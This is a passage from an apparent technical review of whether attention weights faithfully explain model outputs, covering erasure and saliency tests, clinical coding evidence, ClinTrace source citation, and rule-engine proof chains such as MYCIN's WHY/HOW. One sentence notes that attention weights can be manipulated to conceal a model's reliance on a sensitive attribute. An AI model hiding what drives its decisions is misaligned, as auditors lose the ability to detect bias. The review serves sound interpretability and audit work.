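For diabetes, the simple network did much better with the original weights than with the adversary's. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention had learned something real about which words matter. Some of the gap may come from the adversary's lower accuracy, because they took its weights from a run with a larger λ, in which its own F1 had dropped to 0.690. Film reviews provide a cleaner comparison, because the adversary there was as accurate as the original network. The simple network scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights, against 0.905 with the original weights.

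For anaemia, the adversary's weights were as good as the original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that most of these summaries are positive cases, which tend to contain a few words that strongly indicate the condition, and it is hard to train an adversary that ignores them. The anaemia adversary's weights had stayed closer to the original than those in the other tasks. The test also had little room to show a difference, since the simple network already reached 0.873 with equal weights.

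### What each side established

Jain and Wallace showed that a heatmap isn't enough to conclude that a network made its prediction because it attended to the highlighted words. Other attention weights would often have given the same prediction, and the trained adversaries confirm that a whole network can be trained to use such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede this, and say it should make people hesitate to look for the one true explanation in attention weights.

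Their own experiments showed that learned weights aren't arbitrary, because the weights helped a second network that had no access to the context of each word. But the experiments measured this across thousands of summaries taken together. The weights can be useful on average and still be misleading about one patient's alert, and the test can't identify which patients are affected.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that some researchers ask only for a plausible account of a decision, in which case it doesn't matter if other accounts exist. An audit needs a faithful explanation, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that for this purpose it is a problem that very different weights can produce the same output.

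### Erasing the most attended parts

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a test that is easier for attention to pass. Jain and Wallace had asked whether attention identifies the important words of the input. Serrano and Smith asked only whether it identifies the hidden states that matter to the final step, ignoring any earlier mixing of information between words. They tested networks that sorted questions by topic and predicted the ratings of reviews. They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the network's decision changed.

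Erasing the largest weight usually affected the output more than erasing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of the texts, neither erasure changed the decision, even for networks whose final attention layer typically covered ten or fewer sentences. This may be partly because several sentences often support the same answer, so the network can lose any one of them without changing its decision.

Serrano and Smith then erased weights one at a time until the decision changed. If attention ranks importance well, erasing the largest weights first should change the decision quickly. This order took fewer erasures than a random one, but an order based on gradients often took fewer still. In every network that mixed context into its hidden states, the gradient order was the faster of the two at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order. In some networks, the decision did not change until the weights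 on most of the words had been erased, so the few words shaded dark on a display could not have been the whole reason for it.

Mixing also affected these results. Networks in which each word's state drew only on its close neighbours changed their decisions much sooner than recurrent networks did, and networks without mixing changed theirs even sooner. In the networks without mixing, attention was about as good a guide as gradients, or better. This matches the high correlations Jain and Wallace found for their simple network.

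These tests measure how much a word matters but not whether it counts for or against the prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) checked this in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* by removing the part of the input with the largest weight and recording the model's confidence in its original prediction. If the confidence rose, that part had been evidence against the prediction. With raw attention, this happened for 31% of restaurant and business reviews, 28% of news articles and 40% of questions about images. On the metformin note, this error would mean shading "stopped metformin in March" as a reason for the alert when the phrase had made the alert less likely.

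Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient, which can be negative, reduced the errors to 2%, 3% and 6%. Using only the gradient's sign left them at 16%, 18% and 27%, so the gradient's size also helps. Almost every method Liu and colleagues tested made more errors as they added layers to the network. Four standard tests of faithfulness failed to detect these errors, giving explanations similar scores whether they had the direction right or wrong.

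### The case for saliency methods

If researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients, they could simply use the gradients. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, make this argument for saliency methods, which estimate how much each input word contributed to the output. They describe several kinds:

- Gradient × input multiplies the output's sensitivity to a word by the numbers that represent the word. A network can be very sensitive to a position even though the word now there contributes little, and the multiplication corrects for this.
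- Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, because the gradient at the real input can be close to zero even for an important word.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and divides it among the parts of each layer in turn, until it reaches the words.
- Occlusion blanks out a word and measures the change: output with the word − output without it.

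Saliency methods cover the whole calculation from the words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes only one point in the middle. Bastings and Filippova also reject convenience as a reason to prefer attention, because computing a gradient takes one line of code and one extra backward pass through the network.

They don't claim that saliency solves the problem. A text with blanked-out words may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. The same objection applies to the erasure tests above. Some saliency methods have also proved unreliable. Even correct scores only give each word a number, which can't fully explain a complicated network's prediction.

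Their argument concerns developers who want to know which words a model relied on. Attention might still suit other users with other purposes, and they cite a study in which a trained form of attention helped people complete a task faster. They also caution that most of the dispute concerned text classification. In translation, replacing the learned weights with equal ones seriously harms performance, so attention may be more informative there.

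Bastings and Filippova's review also covers evidence that attention weights can be made to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive attribute.

### Consistency across training runs

Hospitals retrain their models as new data arrive. If two training runs produce equally accurate models with different attention weights, the same patient could get the same risk estimate from both, but with different highlighted reasons.

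Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Limitations of Deep Learning Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Research*, tested whether attention weights stay similar when a network is retrained. Their networks used 127 variables from a survey of 33,065 Koreans to identify people with diabetes. They trained each design ten times on overlapping portions of the data and compared each variable's average weight between runs. The AUROC was 0.948 with one attention layer and 0.968 with twenty, but the average correlation between runs was only 0.01 and 0.1, so a variable's weight in one run barely predicted its weight in another.

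They also tried networks that learn a range for each weight instead of a single value. The correlation between runs rose to 0.99 with one attention layer and 0.66 with twenty. But these networks spread their attention almost evenly, so a display of their attention weights would be reproducible but would barely distinguish one variable from another. The sum of the squared attention weights was 0.01, compared with 1 if a single variable got all the attention and 0.008 if the weights were equal.

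Kim and colleagues deliberately included fasting blood glucose, which doctors use to diagnose diabetes. Conventional statistics ranked it second, after age, but it was not among the six most heavily weighted variables in any of the four designs. The top six in all four designs included how much a person walks, and in two they included whether the person had a flu vaccination.

The missing glucose is weaker evidence against attention than it seems. A network might have relied on other variables, in which case the weights would be surprising but faithful. Kim and colleagues compared the weights with differences between people with and without diabetes, not with what each network used. They also entered missing answers as 99,999 while scaling all other values to between 0 and 1. Since the networks multiply values by weights, this could have distorted the weights of any variable with missing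 answers.

The disagreement between runs is harder to dismiss, because either the networks relied on different variables each time or the weights didn't reflect what they relied on. In both cases, an auditor has to use the exact version that produced the alert, since a retrained copy may highlight different variables. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's eight runs, attention varied widely for summaries of patients without diabetes but was surprisingly stable for short film reviews, which suggests that the risk depends on the dataset, at least for text.

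### Tests on transformers and language models

Most of the newer tests evaluate ways to improve on raw attention. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*, compared ways of ranking words in BERT models that classify text. They masked the top-ranked words in steps, up to half the text, and averaged the drop in the model's output for its prediction, with a larger drop indicating a better ranking.

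| Ranking of words | Film review sentences | Full film reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention alone | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Attention with gradients | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

SHAP estimates each word's contribution by masking many combinations of words. Attention alone was clearly better than chance, but worse than SHAP on all three datasets. Adding gradients made attention competitive with SHAP, and the combination needs only one forward and one backward pass, while SHAP needs many passes. The test may favour SHAP slightly, since both work by masking words. The attention scores here use only the weights from BERT's classification token, a position that summarises the text for the output layer. Scores based on attention between ordinary words were lower on every dataset.

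Results on patient data are similar. Fan and colleagues found that attention weighted by gradients was the most consistently faithful method across their models and tasks on hospital time series, and about 15 times faster than integrated gradients. They also added attention layers to recurrent models without losing accuracy. Some developers of transformers for health records use gradients without attention. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) lists two models, ExBEHRT and M-BEHRT, that use integrated gradients or a closely related method.

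*CVTA* (2026) reports a more favourable result for raw attention in a model that predicts measurements taken at irregular times. The test removed either the three most attended variables or the three least attended ones, rescaled the remaining weights, and measured the change in prediction error. Removing the least attended variables had almost no effect, and the paper concludes that the weights are faithful. That small effect is weak evidence, because setting a near-zero weight to zero hardly changes the sum. The test also measures changes in error rather than in the prediction, so it can miss a change that leaves the prediction equally wrong. It doesn't compare attention with any other ranking, and attention fell short in such comparisons in Serrano and Smith's experiments.

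In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed attention directly in four models that generate text. They added a constant to the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation before softmax, in every layer and head. Attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%, but GPT-2 and the smaller of two LLaMA models performed no differently. The larger LLaMA model may have become slightly worse, and gains and losses roughly cancelled out in OPT.

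Dangal and Shakya conclude that such words contribute through the content of their hidden states, not the amount of attention they receive. Their experiment is a limited test of that idea. The average attention weight on one of these words five positions back rose only from about 0.011 to 0.013–0.014, and they did not verify that it rose at the longer distances where they looked for effects. Punctuation also tends to have small transformed states, at least in BERT, so extra attention to it would add little. Moving attention between "eGFR" and "metformin" could have a larger effect. The largest model tested has 3.2 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading language models of 2026.

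*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) reports the effects of removing whole attention layers from five language models, as developers might do to make a model cheaper to run. Across eight datasets, the models could lose up to a third of these layers with only a modest loss of accuracy, but their explanations became less faithful, often erratically and out of proportion to the change in accuracy. A hospital that installs a reduced model therefore can't rely on faithfulness tests of the full model, even if the two are almost equally accurate.

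## Attention used to locate supporting text in medical records

Most of the tests so far checked whether attention shows what made a model give its output. People who work with medical records often only need to find the text that supports the output. For example, when software suggests a billing code for type 2 diabetes, the hospital's coder needs the sentence in the record that justifies it. The coder can then read that sentence and accept or reject the code, regardless of why the software suggested it.

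A source attribution links an assigned code or a generated sentence to the passage that supports it. A reader can recognise a bad link by reading the passage, whereas an unfaithful explanation may look sensible. Attention could therefore be a good way to find supporting passages even if its critics in the 2019 dispute over faithfulness are right.

But a good link shows only that a passage supports an output, meaning that a competent reader would accept the passage as grounds for it. A faithful explanation would also show that the output depended on the passage. For example, a summary of the metformin patient's record might say "kidney function is poor" and link this to "eGFR 27" in the clinic note. The link is correct because an eGFR of 27 does mean poor kidney function, and it would still be correct if the model had written the sentence because of the kidney clinic's letterhead.

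### Evidence marked by professional coders

Medical coding is the best-studied use of source attribution. Coders translate each hospital stay into standard codes for billing and statistics. The US versions of the current system, ICD-10, have about 69,000 codes for diagnoses and 82,000 for procedures. Software that suggests codes also has to show the text that justifies them. Until 2023, researchers had no public reference for checking whether the software had chosen the right text, so they mostly showed examples that looked reasonable.

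*MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023) provided such a reference. Professional coders assigned codes to the records of 302 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III and highlighted only enough text to justify each code, as they would at work. They marked 3,934 passages, averaging about two words each. A separate team coded 52 of the admissions for doctors' fees and tried to mark all the evidence, which produced 5,563 passages.

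Before starting, the two coders on each team independently marked the same three charts. Their agreement was 0.53 for hospital billing and 0.24 for doctors' fees, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. After they reviewed their differences, the scores rose to 0.97 and 0.96, but those figures measure agreement reached by negotiation. Much of the initial disagreement arose because the coders had marked the same fact in different places. A model can therefore point to a valid supporting sentence and get no credit because the coder highlighted another one.

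Cheng and colleagues also tested how well attention finds the marked words, using F1, which the studies in this section give as a percentage. The attention weights of an ordinary coding network scored 36%, and training them to match the coders' highlights raised this to 43%. The scores were 48% and 57% when a matching word counted wherever it appeared in the document, but this method also gives credit for "hr" meaning "hour" when the evidence was "hr" meaning "heart rate".

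In a sample of 50 outputs, the network with trained attention found 30 of 33 single-word passages exactly but only 3 of 17 longer ones. For example, it highlighted only "peptic" in "peptic ulcer disease". A coder could easily find the rest of the phrase, so exact-match scores understate how useful the highlights are.

### AttInGrad

Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, noticed that attention and gradients often make different mistakes. Their method, AttInGrad, multiplies the two, so that a token scores highly only if both consider it important:

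score of token i for code j = αⱼᵢ × ‖xᵢ ⊙ gⱼᵢ‖

Here αⱼᵢ is the attention weight, xᵢ is the list of numbers that represents the token, and gⱼᵢ is the gradient of the output for code j. The bars stand for the length of the resulting list (the square root of the sum of its squares), which is the token's gradient score. Suppose a comma has an attention weight of 0.30 and a gradient score of 0.1, while "diabetes" has 0.10 and 0.8. Attention alone would highlight the comma, but the products are 0.03 and 0.08, so AttInGrad would highlight "diabetes".

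Their network has a final attention layer with a separate row of weights for each code, so nobody has to decide how to combine rows. They trained it ten times and compared the highlights with the MDACE coders' evidence in 61 discharge summaries:

| Source of the highlights | Average F1 | Standard deviation across runs | Cases with nothing highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.6% | 5.3 | 21.1% |
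| Gradient × input | 31.6% | 1.2 | 9.5% |
| AttInGrad | 41.5% | 3.2 | 3.0% |
| Attention trained on marked evidence | 42.2% | 3.7 | 13.5% |

AttInGrad nearly matched the network whose attention was trained on the coders' highlights, and left far fewer codes without evidence. It still needs some marked evidence, because Edin and colleagues used such data to choose the threshold score for highlighting a token.

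Attention did poorly partly because it often highlighted punctuation and other tokens without letters or digits. Such tokens made up 32% of all tokens in the test set but only 6% of those in the marked evidence. When Edin and colleagues set these tokens' scores to zero, attention's F1 rose from 36.5% to 40.2%, still below AttInGrad's.

Edin and colleagues suspect that the network stores information about nearby words in the hidden state of a token such as a comma, and that the final attention layer collects it there. Training doesn't reward one storage place over another, which would explain why the highlights vary so much between runs. In BERT, however, Kobayashi and colleagues found that heavily weighted punctuation contributed very little. A darkly highlighted comma could therefore mean either that the network found nothing useful or that it found something important next to the comma.

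Edin and colleagues also tested faithfulness, which they say no earlier study of explanations for medical coding had done. In one test they removed the top-ranked words, and in another they kept only those words to see whether they were enough to preserve the output. AttInGrad was more faithful than attention alone. It did better than the gradient methods when the top words were removed but slightly worse when only those words remained.

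Training the attention on evidence marked by coders may have made the attention weights look better without changing what the network relies on. With this training, the attention matched the coders' evidence more closely, but the F1 of the network's gradient scores rose only from 31.6% to 32.0%. Edin and colleagues argue that if the network had learned to use better evidence, other explanation methods should have shown it too.

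AttInGrad also can't show whether a word raised or lowered the probability of a code, because neither factor in the formula is ever negative. It might highlight "diabetes" in "no history of diabetes", and a coder who looks only at the highlighted word may miss the "no".

### How close the highlights come

In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) examined how often a hospital's coders would find the right place in a document, which an F1 of 42% doesn't measure. They took two networks trained by Edin and colleagues, the best one trained on marked evidence and the best one trained without it, applied AttInGrad to both, and sorted 586 test cases by how well the highlights matched.

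The better network highlighted at least one correct token in roughly 80% of cases. This is a lenient test, since a token can be a fragment such as "pirin" from "aspirin". Exact matches were much rarer, and both networks achieved one in only 49 cases. Beckh and colleagues also counted near matches, reasoning that it is often enough to direct a coder to the right part of the document. In a near match, the highlights overlap every marked passage, and any extra tokens lie within ten tokens of a marked passage.

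Some highlights that appeared to be failures were good evidence. Two of the researchers, who had basic medical knowledge, compared the network's highlighted words with the coders' marked words in every case where the two did not overlap. In about half of these cases the words meant the same thing, often because the network had found another mention of the condition. The coders sometimes marked inadequate evidence, such as only "in the distant past" for a history of smoking.

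Other highlights were misleading. The networks highlighted "anxiety" as evidence for a depressive disorder, "ACE" (a class of blood-pressure drugs) as evidence for hypertension, and the antiviral acyclovir as evidence for shingles. A drug can suggest a diagnosis, but doctors prescribe many drugs for more than one condition. Beckh and colleagues also say that a drug has no explanatory power if the doctor prescribed it after making the diagnosis. They take these cases as a reminder that feature attribution doesn't reveal causal relations.

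The 80% figure includes highlights for codes that the better network hadn't assigned, since it had assigned the correct code in only 374 of the 586 cases and the study evaluated highlights for the other 212 as well. The study left out codes that the network assigned wrongly, because the coders had marked no evidence for them, so the results don't show what a coder would see next to a wrong code. A coder will probably reject a wrong code if the highlights look irrelevant but may accept it if they look convincing, which Edin and colleagues warn could endanger patients. Only studies of people using such displays can show how often this happens.

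### Writing the evidence before the code

Newer systems can quote the evidence instead of highlighting it. In *From Documents to Spans*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to go through a record, write out each supporting phrase, and then write the code and its official description. The evidence is part of the model's text output, so nobody has to extract it from attention weights.

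The coding model was trained in two stages. It first learned to match about 200,000 short phrases to codes, which gave it examples of rare diagnoses that few full records contain. Another language model had extracted or written many of these phrases. The coding model then learned to code whole records from only 248 documents with evidence, while still training on short phrases.

On MDACE, the method predicted codes with an F1 of 57.2%, compared with 54.8% for the best earlier method in the comparison and 46.0% for the better of two systems built on GPT-5. Of its quotations, 98.9% appeared word for word in the record, and most of the rest had small changes, such as a corrected spelling or an expanded abbreviation. A hospital could automatically check that every quotation is real with a simple text search, though a genuine quotation can still be irrelevant.

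About 74.5% of the quotations overlapped with the coders' evidence. In 54.2%, the shared words made up more than half of the words in either passage. By this measure, "peptic" would not match "peptic ulcer disease", because they share only one word out of three. When GPT-5.1 matched passages by meaning, the F1 was 71.9%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 80% reported by Beckh and colleagues, who used an older code system and counted differently.

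The model writes the quotation before the code, but that order does not show that the quotation led to the code. When Zhang and colleagues trained on full documents alone, adding the evidence raised coding F1 from 36.8% to 43.9%, but this is an average effect of training. When the model writes a code, it can still use the entire record as well as the phrase it has just quoted. Testing whether a particular code depended on the quotation would require changing the quotation and checking whether the code changed too.

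### How ClinTrace cites a summary's sources

Every sentence in a summary needs a source, but the sentences rarely repeat the record word for word. In *Loyola at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, Sethi, Miller and colleagues (2025) tried using attention to find evidence in clinical notes for answers to patients' messages. They got their best results by combining attention with a method that groups similar text.

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, tested attention on a larger scale with a method named ClinTrace. It uses the weights that a language model computes while writing the summary:

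1. Split the record into sentences.
2. For each token the model writes, average its attention to every token in the record over all layers and heads.
3. Add up the averages within each source sentence, and assign the written token to the sentence with the largest total.
4. Let the tokens of each summary sentence vote. The summary sentence cites every source sentence that receives at least a set share of the votes.
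5. Combine the winning totals from step 3, for example by averaging them, into a groundedness score for the summary sentence.
6. Flag sentences with low scores for a clinician to review.

Suppose a note says "Takes metformin 500 mg twice daily" and, further down, "Stopped metformin in March because of nausea". The model writes "Metformin stopped in March". For the word "Metformin", the largest total is 0.020, for the first source sentence. For the other three words, the largest totals are 0.030, 0.024 and 0.026, all for the second sentence. If a citation needs half the votes, the summary cites only the second sentence, which has three of the four. The groundedness score is the average of the four totals, 0.025.

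This score is realistic, since those in the examples that Yan and colleagues print range from 0.015 to 0.035. The highest-scoring source sentence therefore typically receives only a few percent of the attention, and the rest goes to other parts of the record, the instructions, and the text already written. Step 3 also tends to give long sentences higher scores, because they have more tokens to add up.

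Yan and colleagues tested ClinTrace on 1,603 chest X-ray reports and 1,662 online conversations between doctors and patients, 257 of which included an image. They used a general model, Qwen3-8B, and a medical one, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. For the text-only cases, the table gives F1 for the cited sentences and the share of summary sentences whose citations were exactly right:

| Source of the citations | X-ray reports: F1 | X-ray reports: exact | Conversations: F1 | Conversations: exact |
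|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinTrace, medical model | 97.2% | 92.2% | 94.1% | 58.2% |
| ClinTrace, general model | 92.2% | 75.6% | 88.5% | 60.6% |
| Text similarity, general model | 34.9% | 5.0% | 39.8% | 0.4% |
| General model asked to cite its sources | 28.5% | 2.7% | 34.1% | 0.5% |
| Random choice, general model | 27.3% | 2.8% | 31.0% | 0.4% |

Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, provided the correct citations in this test, not clinicians. Yan and colleagues inspected 100 summary sentences by hand and describe the agreement as consistent with earlier work, but don't give a figure. An F1 of 92% therefore means ClinTrace usually chose the same sentences as Claude. Claude saw only the record and the summary, so it could judge which sentences matched in content but not which the summarising model had used.

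The alternatives in the table were also weak. The similarity methods used the models' own encoders or CLIP, a model designed to match images with captions. In the error-detection test below, Yan and colleagues compared ClinTrace with a model designed to measure sentence similarity, but they left that model out of the citation test. The table therefore doesn't show whether attention finds sources better than that model would.

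### Flagging unsupported sentences

A groundedness score that could warn clinicians about invented statements would be more useful than a citation. Claude also judged whether the record supported each summary sentence fully, partly or not at all. Yan and colleagues call fully supported sentences faithful, meaning that they agree with the record, not that an explanation agrees with the model. About 38% of the sentences from each model were not fully supported. Some of these were harmless, such as the heading "IMPRESSION:", which Claude marked as unsupported.

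The AUROC for attention, here the chance that a random sentence with a problem scores lower than a random one without, was 0.77 for the medical model and 0.59 for the general one. The sentence-similarity model, which doesn't use attention, scored 0.76 and 0.70 on the same summaries. So attention did about as well as a simple text comparison for the medical model, and clearly worse for the general one. Its advantage is that the summarising model has already computed the weights, but a hospital can't use them if its vendor supplies only the finished text.

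Yan and colleagues also picked the best way to combine the token scores for each model. Averaging worked best for the medical model but gave an AUROC of only 0.52 for the general model, for which taking the highest token score worked better. A hospital would have to make this choice before knowing which sentences were wrong.

They credit medical training for the difference between the models. That is plausible, but they compared only two models, which were also built from different general models. A hospital shouldn't assume that the scores will work just because a model has medical training.

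When Yan and colleagues withheld the lowest-scoring 20% of the medical model's 3,000 sentences, the share of fully supported sentences in the rest rose from 61.7% to 72.6%. The model had written 1,150 sentences that were not fully supported. The percentages imply that about 490 of these were among the 600 withheld, so roughly four out of five withheld sentences did have a problem. But about 660 problem sentences, more than half, remained in the text that the clinician would see without a warning. Even after withholding 60% of the text, almost one in five remaining sentences had a problem. For the general model, withholding text raised the supported share only from 62.2% to at most about 65%.

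The score may partly reflect where a sentence appears in the summary. In the printed examples, scores tend to fall from beginning to end, which Yan and colleagues relate to attention spreading more thinly as the text grows. Invented explanations also tend to come near the end. One summary ended by suggesting that polycystic ovary syndrome, which nobody in the conversation had mentioned, might explain a patient's infertility. The low score correctly flagged this sentence, but a rule that always flags the last sentence would have done the same.

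### Support without cause

A method can find supporting passages without using the model that produced the output. In *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) trained simple linear models to imitate a coding network and selected the passages that the linear models weighted most. They estimated that a clinician would find 65 of 99 such passages informative, compared with 48 of the passages selected by the network's attention. The ratings came from a program that imitated a clinician's earlier judgements with 67% accuracy, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

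In the original study of this family of networks, a clinician rated passages from 100 records. One method looked for text that resembled the code's official description, and the clinician judged 48 of its passages informative, compared with 46 for attention. When Wood-Doughty and colleagues reconstructed the ratings from incomplete data, attention had 54 informative passages and the similarity method had 48. The similarity method had no access to the network, so its passages can't be evidence of what the network used, but they could still help a coder check the code.

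An auditor who reads a cited passage and the text around it can decide whether the passage justifies the output. The citation alone doesn't show this. In the ClinTrace test with the medical model, 37% of the summary sentences with exactly the right citations were still not fully supported. In another example, a summary read "pleural effusions stable or decreased", but according to the report, the fluid around the right lung had decreased and the fluid around the left was unchanged. The cited sentences were relevant, but the summary didn't specify which lung was improving.

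Citations also don't show what the summary left out or whether other parts of the record contradict it. In the metformin example, the vote discarded the sentence about the patient taking the drug twice a day. That sentence may be out of date, or the patient may have started taking metformin again after March. A clinician who reads only the cited text won't know the record needs checking.

Yan and colleagues call attention-based attribution "correlational, not causal". The difference between correlation and cause matters when an auditor wants to know whether an error will happen again. Suppose a coding model assigns the kidney disease code because of the kidney clinic's letterhead. A reviewer can still confirm the code for every patient who has the disease, because their records contain good evidence for it. The reviewer will see the fault only when a patient with healthy kidneys gets the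 code and nothing in the record supports it. To find the fault sooner, the hospital would have to remove the letterhead from some records and see whether the codes change.

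## How a symbolic proof chain is built and checked

A rule engine's alert depends only on the facts it received and the rules it applied. If neither mentions the kidney clinic, the letterhead played no part in the step from facts to alert, and an auditor can establish this without an experiment.

### Facts, rules and derivations

A fact is a statement about particular things, such as "this patient takes metformin". A rule is an if-then statement with variables that can stand for any patient, drug or number. The "if" part consists of one or more premises, and the "then" part is the conclusion. A derivation is the series of steps from facts to a conclusion, and a proof chain is a stored derivation. A proof checker is a program that tests whether every step in a finished derivation applies a rule correctly.

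The metformin alert needs two rules:

Rule 1: contraindicated(P, metformin) ← eGFR(P, v), v < 30

Rule 2: alert(P, D) ← takes(P, D), contraindicated(P, D)

The arrow means "if" and the commas mean "and". P stands for any patient, D for any drug and v for any number. Under Rule 1, metformin is contraindicated for a patient (the patient should not take it) if their eGFR is below 30. Under Rule 2, a patient who takes a contraindicated drug triggers an alert.

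A-S Medication Solutions' *Metformin Hydrochloride tablets, for oral use* (2026), the official label from one US supplier, still sets the limit at 30. The label uses the word "below", so Rule 1 uses < and a patient at exactly 30 does not trigger the alert.

For the patient with an eGFR of 27, the derivation has five lines:

| Line | Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | takes(patient, metformin) | Fact from the medication list |
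| 2 | eGFR(patient, 27) | Fact from the laboratory |
| 3 | 27 < 30 | Arithmetic |
| 4 | contraindicated(patient, metformin) | Rule 1, from lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | alert(patient, metformin) | Rule 2, from lines 1 and 4 |

The engine treats line 2 as a fact, but the laboratory calculated the 27 before the chain began. It used blood creatinine and, as the FDA explains, other details such as age and sex.

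Now suppose the eGFR is 34. Line 1 still holds, and so does line 2 with the new number, but line 3 becomes 34 < 30, which is false. Rule 1 is now missing a premise, so line 4 can't be derived. That leaves Rule 2 with only one of its two premises, so the system gives no alert. An auditor can trace the absence of an alert to the failed comparison in line 3.

Metformin may still be unsafe for this patient even if neither rule fires. Under the same label, doctors should weigh the benefits and risks of continuing the drug once the eGFR falls below 45. They should also stop it for certain scans that use iodine contrast if the eGFR is between 30 and 60. The label also lists hypersensitivity to metformin and metabolic acidosis as contraindications. For a patient with an eGFR of 34, the system needs a third rule that prompts the doctor to review the prescription.

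### Forward and backward chaining

A rule engine can build the derivation forward from the facts or backward from the conclusion. In forward chaining, the engine finds rules whose premises all hold, adds their conclusions to the facts, and repeats this until nothing new appears. In the metformin case, only Rule 1 can apply on the first pass, because Rule 2 needs the contraindication that Rule 1 derives. Rule 2 produces the alert on the second pass. The third pass adds nothing, so the engine stops.

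Backward chaining starts from a question, such as whether this patient should trigger a metformin alert. The engine finds a rule with a matching conclusion, Rule 2, and turns its two premises into smaller questions. It answers the first from the medication list. For the second, it finds Rule 1, which needs an eGFR, so it looks up the patient's value, 27, and compares it with 30.

Forward and backward chaining give the same five-line derivation when the eGFR is available. If it is missing, a forward chainer cannot apply Rule 1 and moves on, while a backward chainer identifies it as the missing value and can prompt the doctor for it.

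Forward chaining suits a hospital that wants every alert implied by the day's laboratory results. Many engines for Datalog, a simple rule language from the 1980s, work this way. Tantow, Gerlach and colleagues report in *Verifying Datalog Reasoning with Lean* that modern engines can easily compute millions of conclusions on ordinary hardware. Backward chaining suits a consultation about one patient, because the engine examines only the rules relevant to the question.

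### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

MYCIN, a 1970s expert system from Stanford, advised doctors on infections. It worked backward from goals such as identifying the organism, and prompted the doctor for any information it couldn't derive.

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in a book about the project, describes how Edward Shortliffe added a RULE command that displayed the rule behind the current question, at first in the programming language LISP. The team then made MYCIN translate its rules into English so that doctors could read them too. In 1973 a researcher named Gorry argued that a medical program must show the steps and facts of a deduction so that an expert can correct them. Displaying one rule did not show all of these. Randall Davis turned RULE into WHY, added a HOW command, and built the record that let users follow a whole chain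 of rules.

Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe this record, which they call the history tree, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Each node is a goal, and MYCIN recorded there how it had tried to reach that goal, by asking the user or trying rules. For each rule, it recorded whether the rule succeeded and, if not, why. When a rule needed a value that MYCIN didn't have yet, finding that value became a new goal one level down.

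In the chapter's main example, MYCIN's 15th question about a blood culture is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, MYCIN prints that the answer will help determine the organism's category, followed by RULE037 in two parts. The first part lists the premises already established: the organism is gram-negative (a staining test result), rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). The second part gives the remaining premise and the conclusion: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria.

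The doctor types WHY again and moves one level up the tree. MYCIN answers that it needs the category to determine the organism's identity, using RULE003. HOW moves down the tree. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative, it cites RULE027. When the doctor asks about the gram stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor answered. Every branch the doctor follows down ends either in a rule with no further premises to look up or in something the doctor entered.

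MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it showed the one rule that could have identified streptococcus and the clause that failed, which required a round organism when this one was rod-shaped. In another case, it reported that it had skipped RULE112 to avoid circular reasoning. The rule depended on the organism's identity, which MYCIN was still determining.

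A reader can use such a record to trace a mistake to a specific entry, including one in the chapter itself. The sample history tree shows RULE009 failing at its first clause, which requires a gram-negative organism, but the sample dialogue describes the organism as gram-negative. The second clause, which requires a round organism, should have failed instead. This is probably a slip in the illustration.

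MYCIN's chains are weaker than the metformin derivation in one respect, because they give a degree of support for a conclusion and do not prove it. Most of MYCIN's rules carry a certainty factor, a number that expresses how strongly an expert believed the conclusion if the premises were definitely true. RULE027 gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (growing without oxygen). MYCIN then treated "facultative" as established, and the first WHY answer lists it next to the gram stain without a number. The doctor sees the 0.8 only by asking HOW. For another organism, MYCIN listed the certainty totals for *E. coli*, which rose from the 0.3 entered by the user to 0.47, 0.55 and then 0.74 as it applied three rules. An auditor can recalculate these totals.

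Darlington, in *Using Explanation Facilities in Healthcare Expert Systems*, calls this kind of record a rule trace. Tong, in *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System*, reports that almost all commercial expert-system shells (software kits for building expert systems) later adopted it. Its best-known critic, William Clancey of the MYCIN team, objected that the rules didn't include the medical reasons behind them.

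### Conclusions that rest on a missing fact

Many medical rules require that something is not true, and Rule 1 should be one of them. As written, it accepts any eGFR in the record, so a patient whose eGFR was 27 in January and 50 in June would still trigger the alert. To use only the latest result, the rule needs another premise stating that there is no later result.

Logic programming has two kinds of "not". Default negation holds when the system can't derive a statement from the information it has. Classical negation requires explicit evidence that the statement is false. For example, if a patient's record contains no pregnancy test, "not pregnant" holds by default, but it would need evidence such as a negative test to hold in the classical sense.

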